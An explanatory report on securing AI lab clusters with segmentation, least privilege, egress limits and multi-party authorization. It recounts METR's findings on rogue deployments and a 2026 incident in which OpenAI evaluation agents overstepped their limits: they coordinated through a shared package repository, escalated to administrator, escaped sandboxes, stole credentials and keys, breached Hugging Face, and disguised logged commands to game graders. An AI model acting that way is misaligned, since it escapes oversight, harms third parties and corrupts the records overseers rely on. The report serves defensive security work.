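# Segmentation, least privilege and multi-party authorization in AI lab clusters

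## Lab clusters, rogue deployments and blast radius

A computing cluster is a large group of computers that work together over a fast network. AI laboratories such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI use clusters to train models, run experiments and answer customers' requests. AI agents do a growing share of the work on these machines. An agent is a language model coupled to a program that lets it run commands and call other software. Given a task, the model chooses a step, carries it out and uses the result to choose the next one. Laboratories run thousands of agents on the same infrastructure that trains and stores their most valuable models.

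Security engineers have long had ways to limit the damage when somebody takes over part of a network. They can divide the network into zones (segmentation), give each program only the permissions it needs (least privilege), restrict outgoing traffic (egress limits) and require several people to approve a dangerous action (multi-party authorization). They developed these controls to guard against human intruders and careless or dishonest employees. In an AI laboratory, the same controls also determine how much of the cluster a group of AI agents could take over if the agents began acting outside human control, and how much people could then recover.

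### What a cluster contains

Laboratories publish little about how they lay out their clusters. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study of how AI companies use their own systems internally, acknowledges a significant information gap on this point. But the main parts of a cluster can be inferred from what a laboratory has to do.

Training jobs run on thousands of specialised chips at once, often for weeks. They produce the model's weights, a very large set of numbers. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on other hardware. Inference servers load the weights from dedicated storage and generate the model's answers for customers and for the laboratory's own staff and agents. When an agent writes code, the code normally runs in a sandbox, a container or virtual machine that isolates it from the rest of the computer. Researchers use sandboxes for experiments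 and for evaluations, which test what a model can do.

Shared services are systems that several groups of machines or agents use, such as a central log or a package repository (a store of ready-made software libraries). They are easy to overlook, but two sandboxes with no direct connection are indirectly connected if both can read from and write to the same repository. The management plane is the set of systems that start jobs, set network rules, control machines and issue credentials, which are passwords, tokens or keys that prove identity and carry permissions. Anyone who controls the management plane can therefore give themselves access to nearly everything else.

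Agents may be able to reach several of these parts at once. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) write in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper led by the research institute GovAI, that internal agents may have access to model weights, safety evaluation pipelines and production code, and may be able to launch training runs.

### From a request to running code

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes how an agent works inside a cluster that runs Kubernetes, widely used open-source software that assigns programs to machines. The paper's agent manages the cluster itself, but a research agent would work in much the same way.

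Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out why last night's evaluation scored lower than expected and to rerun it. The agent program sends the request to an inference server, where the model works out a first step, such as reading the logs. The program calls the log service with a credential, which the service checks before responding. The model then writes a script to repeat the evaluation, and the agent program requests a sandbox to run it in. The management plane picks a machine, starts a container and places a credential inside so the script can fetch its data. The script downloads a library from the package repository, runs, and returns its output to the model. The agent may then save notes in a memory database, request a larger job on more chips, or hand part of the work to other agents.

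Since the researcher typed a one-sentence request, the agent has used an inference server, a log service, the management plane, a sandbox and a package repository, and has held at least one credential. Most of those steps required some system to decide whether to let a request through, and the researcher probably saw none of those decisions.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* lists any credential that the agent or its tools can reach as an asset at risk. Tools matter because an agent with few permissions can still do damage through a tool that has many. The paper also lists the audit trail, which records who took each action. If an intruder can edit that record, the people investigating afterwards can't tell which parts to trust.

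### The basic terms

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The definition does not depend on motive. If an agent starts twenty more agents on spare machines only to finish its assigned task sooner, and no human knew or agreed, those twenty are a rogue deployment.

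Blast radius is everything an intruder or rogue agent can read, change or control, starting from one compromised point. It usually extends beyond the permissions granted at that point, so security engineers have to trace each chain of access to its end to determine it. For example, if an agent's only unusual permission is to publish packages to the shared repository, its blast radius includes the repository, every machine that automatically installs packages from it, and everything the credentials on those machines give access to.

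The four controls interrupt the chains at different points. Segmentation divides the cluster into zones with restricted connections between them, so that compromising one does not give access to the others. The restriction has to be enforced from outside the zone, because an intruder who has taken over the zone can change any firewall rule that a program inside it can edit. Least privilege means giving each person, program or agent only the permissions its current task needs. Egress is traffic that leaves a zone or the cluster, and laboratories commonly limit it with an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations that blocks all others. Multi-party authorization requires two or more people to approve an action before it runs. The system itself must enforce this requirement, rather than relying on staff to follow a written policy.

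In the example of the repeated evaluation, segmentation determines whether the sandbox can connect to weight storage. Least privilege determines whether the credential in the sandbox could also start a training job. Egress limits apply if the script tries to send data to an address outside the company. If the agent found a way to request a copy of the weights, multi-party authorization would hold the request until a second employee approved it.

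Partial recapture means regaining trusted human control of some zones while others remain compromised or switched off. It depends heavily on work engineers did beforehand. In a cluster with no internal boundaries, nobody can be confident that one part is secure while an intruder controls another, so the only safe choice is to shut everything down.

### Why an agent differs from an outside intruder

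An outside attacker has to break into a network, steal a credential and find machines to work from. Each step takes effort and may leave a trace, such as a login from an unfamiliar device or a connection at an odd hour. An internal AI agent can skip these steps because the lab has already given it network access, a valid credential and computing power. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts a customer chatbot, which cannot execute code on company servers or modify production systems, with an internal research system, which might be able to do both.

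Ordinary access checks are poor at catching misuse of this kind because they are based on who is making a request and from which machine. *Beyond Zero* (2026), a paper on company security, describes a hypothetical AI sales agent that has permission to read sales reports but tries to open a highly sensitive strategy document. The agent and the employee who prompted it both have valid certificates from an authorised machine, so the standard check lets the request pass. Only a further check that compares the employee's job with the nature of the document has the information needed to detect the problem.

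A laboratory can also run many copies of one model at once. Because the copies share the same weights, a circumstance that leads one to overstep is likely to affect others. Chris Painter, METR's president, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that the speed and volume of agent activity often make detailed human supervision impossible, as Krishnan reported in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (2026).

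A rogue agent also has some disadvantages compared with an outside attacker. It needs chips that the laboratory owns and can switch off, whereas an outside attacker uses machines the defender does not control. The laboratory can also read much of what the agent writes as it works. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) records that the most advanced models relied on reasoning in plain language for hard tasks, so monitoring that reasoning is likely to work. The laboratory loses both advantages if the weights leave the cluster and the model runs elsewhere, which is a large part of why laboratories guard the weights more closely than other files.

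### METR's Frontier Risk Report

The most direct evidence of how far agents inside real laboratories could have gone comes from a pilot assessment that METR ran between 16 February and 16 March 2026 and published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model or models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public facts could appear publicly, and METR then wrote the public report. METR assessed each company with its safeguards, and designed the assessment to be repeated periodically, independent of any model's release.

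METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. To assess means, it used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenge tasks, and found that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks if progress was easy to verify. They did much worse on tasks that required strategic judgment, stealth or a sense of how an adversary would respond.

The report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some of those agents broke out of sandboxes or gained permissions that nobody had given them. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived or overreached to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, though, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term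 power. The motive it had evidence for was getting the job marked as done, and extra computing power can help with that.

An agent's permissions affect its opportunity to set up a rogue deployment. In 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a broadcast that mixes METR's findings with the host's own explanation, Rob Wiblin says that an agent working for an employee can usually use that person's normal tools, including those that start cloud jobs. Many people at technology companies also run their agents in a mode that skips approval requests, so the agent can do everything its user is allowed to do. Such an agent could take roughly as much computing power as its user could and set up machines to run more agents. The small foothold Wiblin describes would be enough to run about one copy of an existing frontier model.

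Such a foothold would be easier to miss if a developer doesn't keep good track of its chips. Charnock and colleagues point to METR's observation that developers vary in how thoroughly they track their internal use of computing power. The weak spot also remained after the pilot. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a later review at OpenAI found a potential way for the company's Codex agents to act with their users' full permissions.

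Access to weights was better protected, at least at some companies. Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve it, according to 80,000 Hours. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, but Wiblin could not establish whether it was in force by May 2026, and he knew of no such protection at Meta. An agent with all of one researcher's permissions would therefore have needed another person's approval to access the weights at some companies, but possibly not at others.

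METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. METR meant that agents could not hide a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or make one that would survive a high-priority effort to shut it down.

Both tests assume a company that has already noticed something and is trying hard. They don't establish how long a small deployment might run before anyone looks, or what it might change in the meantime. The reassuring half of the conclusion also rests largely on the mistakes agents made in early 2026. To stay hidden, a deployment would have had to keep its credentials alive, maintain backup copies and leave logs, billing records and transcripts that were consistent with one another, and agents made too many mistakes for that. If they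 stop making those mistakes, companies will have to rely more on the limits built into the cluster. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months "absent stronger alignment, security, and monitoring", according to the passage of the report quoted in Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*.

METR acknowledges that the pilot had weaknesses as a form of accountability. Any company could leave silently at any point before it approved non-public information for publication, so the four named participants are the ones that stayed. Companies could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR flagged a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly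 relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Readers therefore cannot tell from the report which laboratory gave its agents the loosest permissions. However, the companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole, and METR stands by its conclusions.

The findings describe the models of early 2026. In July, four months after the assessment window closed, internal OpenAI agents escaped their sandbox and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. METR had tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, but no second Frontier Risk Report seems to have appeared by 20 November. METR published two narrower pieces of work that month. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers only one company, but on better terms than the pilot's, because METR could disclose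 whether Anthropic had used its power to redact and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) give capability results for public models. They report fast progress in the skills that matter for AI research and say this progress is becoming harder to measure.

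## How agents spread through OpenAI's research environment in 2026

The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 was one stage of a longer compromise that began inside OpenAI's research environment in the spring. The compromise reached furthest into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. The most detailed account is the technical report OpenAI published after its investigation.

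OpenAI gave each training or evaluation run its own containers and controlled their network access separately. Some runs had no internet access, and others could browse through a central web cache. To keep containers from contacting public package registries directly, OpenAI ran an internal package repository using JFrog's Artifactory software. It fetched packages from outside and kept copies for the agents to install. OpenAI wanted to prevent uncontrolled outbound traffic and see what its models did on the network, while letting them install the software they needed.

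### May: agents leave each other messages

On 8 May an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on files in Google Drive. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible, because the run had no internet access. The agent tried to get online through the repository, failed, and incidentally left a file there. On 12 May another agent, which lacked a protein database file, deliberately left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By 13 May other agents had found notes like this and begun adding their own.

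OpenAI had given the agents a shared credential for installing packages, and the same credential let them write where other agents could read. They could therefore share information without breaking anything. The separation between sandboxes failed because it depended on agents using the package repository, Artifactory, only to fetch software. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the report of an outside inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, says that Artifactory is not explicitly designed to keep its users' activity separate. An agent stuck on a task could now use whatever agents in other runs had found.

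On 26 May agents reached the internet through the package repository, which was allowed to contact outside servers so that it could fetch packages. The agents got it to make requests for them. That day other agents, which did have access to the web cache, used leaked Hugging Face user tokens to create a repository and set up a relay on Hugging Face's public platform. An OpenAI service for retrieving web content had also let them write to an outside site. OpenAI has no evidence that this episode led to the July intrusion. An internal team noticed some of the messages and the forbidden internet access around this time, and OpenAI now concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

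### 26 June: a shared credential becomes an administrator's

The next stage came during evaluations on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran these evaluations with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full capabilities. On 26 June, agents in one of them used the shared credential and a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to obtain administrator credentials.

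OpenAI had treated the shared credential as a low-risk permission to install packages, but the repository could not reliably distinguish ordinary users from administrators, so the credential was not low-risk. Any of the many runs that held it could have tried to gain administrator access. The agents created administrator accounts and, from 29 June, ran their own commands inside the service. This gave them control of a system from which other runs installed software.

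A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym evaluation, who were using the repository as a message board and a route through the network, but on-call staff advised the responders that they did not need to stop the run. The agents' traffic brought the repository down on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it without the shared credential and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents were on the public internet again shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July. The rebuild had closed one way of abusing the repository, but the repository still connected the sandboxes to each other and to the outside.

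### 9 July: the way out

After the restart, researchers launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents. On 9 July, one of them gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox, and a second independently did the same later that night. The second agent then tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it, so it went out through the repository instead.

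The outbound controls worked as designed and blocked direct connections from the agent's machine. However, the agent could still send requests to the repository, a separate machine that was allowed to make outbound connections. Blocking direct connections would have contained the agent only if no service it could reach could be used to make outbound connections for it.

Once online, the agents could use credentials that strangers had accidentally published. They also took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet, and used it as a base outside OpenAI's network.

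That same day, agents replaced a trusted container image in the repository's cache with one of their own. Any OpenAI workload that requested the trusted image could have received and run the agents' version, even on machines that no agent had reached. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload did so.

### 11 to 13 July: Hugging Face

Agents in several runs inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to their tasks. On 10 July one of them found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the message board.

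At Hugging Face, the boundary between users' data and the company's own code failed first. The company processes the datasets that users upload, for instance to show a preview, and its processing machines should have treated them only as data. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset caused one of those machines to run the intruder's code. The agents then took credentials for the company's cloud services and clusters and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend.

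Most of what followed depended on permissions that were already in place. Anzenna's *the agent was cheating on a test*, a security vendor's analysis of Hugging Face's technical timeline, lists several weaknesses, including a fixed database password stored where the processing program could read it. A program on a processing machine could also obtain the machine's own cloud credentials. The most serious weakness was that Hugging Face used one credential with full administrator rights to connect an internal service to several clusters. Whoever designed this had to assume that only the service would ever hold the credential.

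According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 processing machines, gained full control of at least one production node (a machine that belongs to a cluster) and downloaded four private code repositories. Starting from one processing program, they gained administrator-level access across multiple clusters in under 13 hours. Anzenna says the agents became administrators of two clusters within a second of each other, while OpenAI describes administrator-equivalent access to one cluster and the creation of a privileged program in another. Agents also used a stolen key to join Hugging Face's private network from outside, which let them bypass the network restrictions around its source code.

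Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Anzenna points out that 4,914 of these took place in OpenAI's sandbox or on the outside base before the agents had reached Hugging Face.

The attack had mostly subsided before Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July. At around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues identified as the attack's main coordinators. The researchers suspect that an outside process ended the runs, but don't know which one or why.

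Agents were still at work on OpenAI's repository. On the morning of 13 July they ran code inside it and stole the signing key it used to issue credentials. Anyone with that key could forge an administrator's credential.

### 19 July: from the repository to the management plane

Six days later, agents running a different internal model found the stolen key among leftover files and used it to regain administrator access to the repository. That day, the agents also broke out of one of the repository's containers and took control of the node running it. Containers on the same machine share an operating system kernel, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape its container. This node's kernel had a publicly known flaw.

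From there, agents became administrators of the cluster that ran the repository. They obtained tokens for the service that stored OpenAI's secrets, its cloud identity system, and the system that built and tested software for the research environment. With these, they had reached parts of the management plane. They also created public entry points that could have exposed a limited part of the research infrastructure to internet traffic.

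OpenAI's timeline only partly fits this progression from container to node to cluster. Agents had taken build-system tokens from a compromised machine's disk and read 956 secrets by 14:43 UTC, more than an hour before the recorded takeover of the node at 15:59. The credentials on that disk were apparently enough to open the secrets service, whether or not the container's isolation worked. The secrets included credentials for the tool OpenAI used to monitor its own security.

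That tool had raised an alert at 12:03, before any of these steps. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data, product functionality or availability. But it names only a few of the 956 secrets, so outsiders cannot trace every chain of access fully or rule out that one led towards model weights.

### Boundaries that held

The agents did not get into Hugging Face's main production database. OpenAI had reported in its preliminary disclosure that the models breached it, but SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach*, which draws on Hugging Face's later reconstruction, corrects this. The database accepted connections only over a private link and from approved network addresses, so the credentials the agents had collected were not enough to get in. According to Anzenna, two attempts to connect timed out. The agents did get into a smaller internal database,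 the one with the readable password, which held five datasets that appeared to relate to ExploitGym or CyberGym, a similar benchmark.

Least privilege also limited what agents could do with some stolen credentials. One agent obtained the temporary credentials of a Hugging Face production node, which let it read information about that node and the programs on it. OpenAI reports that the cluster denied the agent's requests for a wider listing of the cluster and for its stored secrets. Anzenna adds that the cloud provider's permission rules blocked every attempt to change anything with the node's credentials. Least privilege did not contain the intrusion, however, because other agents obtained credentials with wider permissions and used them to read cluster secrets.

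Some boundaries held only in part:

- Hugging Face's dataset software refused to fetch from addresses that were not on its allowlist. The agents gave up on that approach and attacked the same software through files it already had permission to open.
- Anzenna credits a Hugging Face policy with blocking a malicious build script. OpenAI reports that agents did trigger an automated build workflow, which sent a signal out over the network, but that nothing they changed reached a release. Hugging Face checked its container images and published packages and found them clean.
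- Agents had full control inside the Modal customer's container. Modal confirmed that they did not get from there into its platform.
- Agents tried and failed to regain administrator rights over OpenAI's rebuilt repository on 9 July. It withstood them for four days.

Some controls that failed at Hugging Face, such as an unranked alert, needed a person or a program to notice something. Others, such as a readable password and an all-powerful credential, were badly configured mechanisms. Anzenna is therefore only partly right to conclude that the controls that held made an action impossible, while those that failed depended on noticing. Comparing neighbouring routes is more useful. Each refusal delayed the agents, but several times they found another way to the same place, or to somewhere nearly as useful.

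### What METR and Redwood could check

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits in July and August. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the main message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

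Twelve hundred agents were a small part of the tens of thousands that researchers had launched, but those that found the board behaved very much alike. Of 533 agents that had been using it for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part. So when one agent discovered a credential or a flaw, hundreds could soon use it. An estimate of blast radius based on a single agent's permissions would miss this.

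The agents were trying to pass their tests. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. OpenAI describes agents hunting for solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they believed it would reject answers obtained by cheating. As far as the investigators understand, OpenAI had never switched on such a check. If so, the agents could have passed with the answers they had worked out soon after the board started, and the attack on Hugging Face gained them nothing.

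OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine, supplied the data and had the right to redact non-public information. The investigators report no important redactions beyond those they marked. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the research model. They estimate that their roughly 1,300 transcripts, which record step by step what each agent did, cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

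The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors, expect that they missed others, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

The records had also become less reliable. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained entries in which an agent had disguised the command it was running. All the cases the outside investigators found were small tests. In a passage on cheating in training, OpenAI states that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. If that statement also covers the July evaluations, it is hard to reconcile with the disguised commands in the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators.

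The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise or anything after 13 July. The figures for the message board have independent support, and Hugging Face has published evidence about its own systems. OpenAI is the only source for the events of 19 July and for most of what is public about which boundaries failed inside the company.

### Whether this was a rogue deployment

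On a strict reading of METR's definition, the July evaluations did not involve a rogue deployment, which is one that runs without human knowledge or permission. People at OpenAI had approved and launched the evaluations and knew that the agents were running. OpenAI describes agents that redirected other agents and planted control scripts on Hugging Face's machines, but none that started new copies of a model on hardware they had taken over.

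Nobody had given the agents permission to talk to each other, leave their sandboxes or enter another company's systems, and their instructions limited them to one specified flaw in one target program. Staff had seen parts of the behaviour in May and June, but OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July. It seems most accurate to call the case unauthorised activity inside authorised runs, which was close to a rogue deployment in its effects but not in how it started.

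All of these agents belonged to an evaluation that OpenAI had started and could look up, so responders could stop them by halting ExploitGym. By 20 July, responders had blocked new launches. Agents that had set themselves up on spare machines would have been harder to stop, because they would not have appeared on any list of runs. METR judged in the spring that a rogue deployment could not survive a high-priority effort to shut it down, and that judgment has therefore not been properly tested.

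## Separating training, inference and research environments

Separate containers did not keep OpenAI's agents apart, because the containers could all reach the same package repository. Engineers dividing a cluster have to account for every path between its parts, including those through storage, shared services and the machines that administer everything else. They start by working out which parts need to exchange data.

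### The four zones of a supercomputer

An AI cluster is a kind of supercomputer, and national laboratories and universities have long experience securing supercomputers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) guide *High-Performance Computing Security Architecture, Threat Analysis, and Security Posture* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024; Special Publication 800-223) divides a supercomputer into four zones.

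- The access zone contains the machines through which people log in and move data in or out. It is the only zone with a direct connection to outside networks.
- The management zone contains the job scheduler, the configuration database, and the identity and logging services. It corresponds to the management plane.
- The computing zone contains the machines that run users' jobs and the high-speed network between them.
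- The data storage zone contains archives and parallel file systems, which spread files over many servers so that thousands of machines can read them at once.

Under NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Overlay* (2025), a draft set of rules based on these zones, users may log in to the access zone and to the computing machines the scheduler has assigned to them. Only administrators may log in to the management and storage servers, and they should reach the management zone by a path that users do not share.

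A laboratory could keep the access and management zones much as they are, but a single computing zone is too broad. Training jobs hold the weights of unfinished models, while inference servers hold finished weights and process text from outside users. Sandboxes run code that no human has read, which makes them the most likely place for a compromise to begin, and they rarely need the weights. A laboratory therefore needs at least three computing zones and should split its storage in the same way.

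NIST's scheme also assumes a human user who arrives from outside. The draft requires multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone) on entry, then lets the same identity move between machines without it. An agent already inside the cluster never goes through the entry check, so security has to rely more on the cluster's internal borders.

### What has to cross the borders

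Training needs enormous amounts of data from outside. The draft overlay acknowledges that firewalls can slow large transfers, and suggests inspecting a copy of the traffic while the original goes through without delay. Inspecting a copy can reveal an attack, but not in time to stop the first harmful file. Attackers got into Hugging Face through a malicious dataset, so a laboratory would be safer unpacking and converting incoming data on machines that have access to nothing else.

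A training job exports its weights as a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model at one moment. A laboratory moves a finished model to its inference servers fairly rarely and knows which file they should receive. The servers can check the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, against the expected value and reject any file that doesn't match. They don't need to send weights back.

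Researchers need scores, charts and transcripts. These files are small, but agents write much of their content, so the programs that receive them should only store and display them.

Reinforcement learning greatly increases the traffic between environments. A model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training job adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. When the task is to write software, an inference server produces each step, a sandbox runs it, and the score goes to the training job, which sends updated weights back to the inference server. This cycle repeats throughout the run. OpenAI traced the first notes on the agents' message board to training runs.

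A laboratory cannot completely separate training from sandboxes, but it can limit what passes between them. Commands go into the sandbox, text and scores come out, and the sandbox has no network route to weight storage or any training machine.

### Layers of separation

The strongest way to divide a network is to use separate cables and switches. Guo and colleagues highly recommend several physical networks, each connecting only the machines that need it. One should be a management network, which connects to a small controller inside each machine. The controller works independently of the machine's operating system, so administrators can switch the machine off or reinstall its operating system even when its software has stopped responding.

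Physically separating networks does not always isolate the machines on them. Meta (2024) described a training cluster with two independent networks: a frontend for incoming data, checkpoints and logs, and a backend for traffic between accelerators, the chips that perform training calculations. Meta separated them so that it could develop and expand the training network without depending on the rest of the data centre. Each training machine needs both networks, so an intruder who controls a machine can use both.

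Virtual networks share the same cables. Switches or software label each packet with the network it belongs to, and firewalls control what can pass from one network to another. Engineers can change these boundaries in minutes, and so can anyone who takes over the software that sets them.

The high-speed network between accelerators can also be partitioned. On InfiniBand, a network technology common in supercomputers, a central program called the subnet manager gives each network card a list of partitions, and cards with no partition in common cannot exchange data. Ethernet clusters use virtual networks for the same purpose. Neither method covers the dedicated links between accelerators inside one server, such as Nvidia's NVLink, which *The Life of a Token* (2026) lists separately from the networks between servers.

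Kubernetes, the software that assigns programs to machines, can separate environments by cluster or, more weakly, by namespace. Each cluster has its own control program and administrators. A namespace is a named group inside one cluster, to which administrators can attach permissions. By default, programs in different namespaces can contact each other, and may run on the same machine. Once agents had become administrators of OpenAI's repository cluster on 19 July, namespaces would not have contained them, but a second cluster with separate credentials might have.

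On a single machine, the choice is between containers and virtual machines. Abhishek Bhardwaj, an OpenAI engineer, compared them in a conference talk on 1 July 2026, a week before agents reached the internet through the rebuilt repository. According to the technology news site The Stack, he started with the simplest arrangement, running the model's commands as ordinary programs. These run fast but interact directly with the kernel, the core of the operating system, so a kernel flaw could give them control of the whole machine. A container hides other programs and files from them and limits their memory and processor use, but it shares the host machine's kernel.

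Google's gVisor intercepts many of a container's requests before they reach the kernel, so an attacker may need one flaw in gVisor and another in the kernel. A microVM, a stripped-down virtual machine, has its own kernel. An agent with full control inside it still has to break through the virtualisation software to reach the physical machine. Bhardwaj favoured microVMs but did not claim that they were impossible to escape.

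| Layer | What enforces it | What an intruder with full control of one machine can still reach |
|---|---|---|
| Separate physical networks | Cables and switches | Other machines on every network the compromised machine is plugged into |
| Virtual networks and firewalls | Switches, firewalls or software on each machine | Whatever the rules allow, and more if the compromised machine enforces its own rules |
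| Partitions of the accelerator network | The subnet manager, network cards and switches | Every machine in the same partition |
| Separate Kubernetes clusters | A control program for each cluster | Programs and credentials on that machine, and everything those credentials open |
| Kubernetes namespaces | One control program for all of them | Programs on that machine from any namespace, and programs elsewhere unless network rules block them |
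| Virtual machines | Virtualisation software on the physical machine | From inside one: its permitted connections, unless the virtualisation software has a flaw. From the physical machine: every virtual machine on it |
| Containers | The kernel they share | From inside one: its permitted connections, unless the kernel has a flaw. From the physical machine: every container on it |

These layers limit connections, but administrator rights can spread in other ways. Guo and colleagues warn that, depending on configuration, full control of one compute node may give full control of every system in the cluster, because the machines of a supercomputer often accept one another's identification of a user without checking it.

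### Why a training job is hard to divide

Engineers train a large model across thousands of accelerators. Each accelerator computes its share of a step and exchanges results with others before the next step can begin, so one slow exchange can hold up the whole job.

To keep the exchange fast, clusters use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads or writes another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor in each transfer. Huang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying RDMA for Distributed Inference and Training at Scale*, explain how ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, uses RDMA in its recommendation systems. The receiving program registers an area of memory and gives the sender its address and a key, and the sender can then write there directly. In clusters built for large models, the card can access an accelerator's memory directly, according to *The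 Life of a Token*.

Transfers of this kind gain speed by skipping the usual checks. Guo and colleagues point out that they may bypass the kernel and therefore the access rules it enforces. Performance tuning can weaken access control further. ByteDance registers memory in large blocks, of 4 megabytes for example, because registering an area for every message would add delay. A key can then cover much more memory than one message needs.

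ByteDance's measurements give some idea of how much speed a laboratory would lose by sending this traffic back through the operating system, where software could check it. Using RDMA and limiting bursts of data cut the 99th-percentile delay in sending updates from the training machines by up to 74% compared with TCP, the ordinary internet protocol. The figure is only a rough guide to language-model training, because the test used 346 machines training a recommendation system and did not measure how much a firewall would slow traffic.

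RAND, a research organisation, includes in its baseline controls for AI systems a firewall that scans all requests and responses for signs of attack. A laboratory could place one at the edge of a training zone, but could hardly place one between the accelerators within a job, where it would have to keep up with hundreds of gigabits per second on each link.

The format of the data is less of an obstacle, because RoCE, the common way to run RDMA over Ethernet, puts the data into ordinary internet packets that standard tools can inspect. But the packets mostly contain long lists of numbers, so an inspector would struggle to tell a corrupted update from a genuine one.

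Encryption is not a ready substitute either. The draft overlay states that encrypting traffic inside a supercomputer may not be practical yet, and suggests private networks with no route to the outside. The final overlay (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026), published in May, adapts 60 security controls to these systems and lists training AI models among their uses.

A laboratory can still practically control which machines may communicate, but not what they send to each other. All the machines in one job have to communicate, so the job is roughly the smallest zone the laboratory can enforce. If an intruder gains full control of one machine, the security team should treat the whole job as compromised, including the current state of the weights.

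A network without partitions is a single zone. Meta built its backend network to carry data between any two accelerators in the cluster. It later reported that its clusters had grown from about 4,000 accelerators to 24,000 and then 129,000 in less than two years, and that reinforcement learning and distributed inference had brought new network requirements. According to Guo and colleagues' 2024 guide, virtualisation software can keep zones small on such a network by placing each job that spans several machines in its own isolated zone.

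Inference is easier to divide. A large model may need several accelerators or servers to produce one answer, but separate copies of the model do not need to exchange data, so each copy can be its own zone.

A zone also needs to keep consecutive jobs separate, because one job's data may still be in a machine's memory or accelerators when the next job starts. Guo and colleagues recommend clearing the accelerators, checking the firmware and restarting the machine between jobs. The stolen signing key that agents left in OpenAI's repository shows that leftover data can be dangerous.

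### Shared storage and shared services

Two zones with no network connection between them may still share a file system. In most supercomputers, the operating system of each machine that mounts the file system decides which users may open which files. An intruder who controls one of these machines can bypass these checks and, as Guo and colleagues warn, gain complete control of all the data in the file system. If sandbox hosts share a file system with the training machines, an intruder who controls one sandbox host can reach the training data and checkpoints.

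The simplest solution is a separate file system for each zone. Alternatively, the storage service itself can check the identity behind every request. Guo and colleagues also recommend encrypting files with a different key for each user or group, so that even an administrator cannot read them without the key. But a job needs the key to use its data, so encryption does not protect that data from an intruder on the job's own machines.

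Services need the same scrutiny, though not all of them connect zones. A central log that every zone can write to but only investigators can read does not let one sandbox influence another. A service connects zones if one zone can write something that another reads, or if the service makes requests to other systems on a caller's behalf, and the package repository did both.

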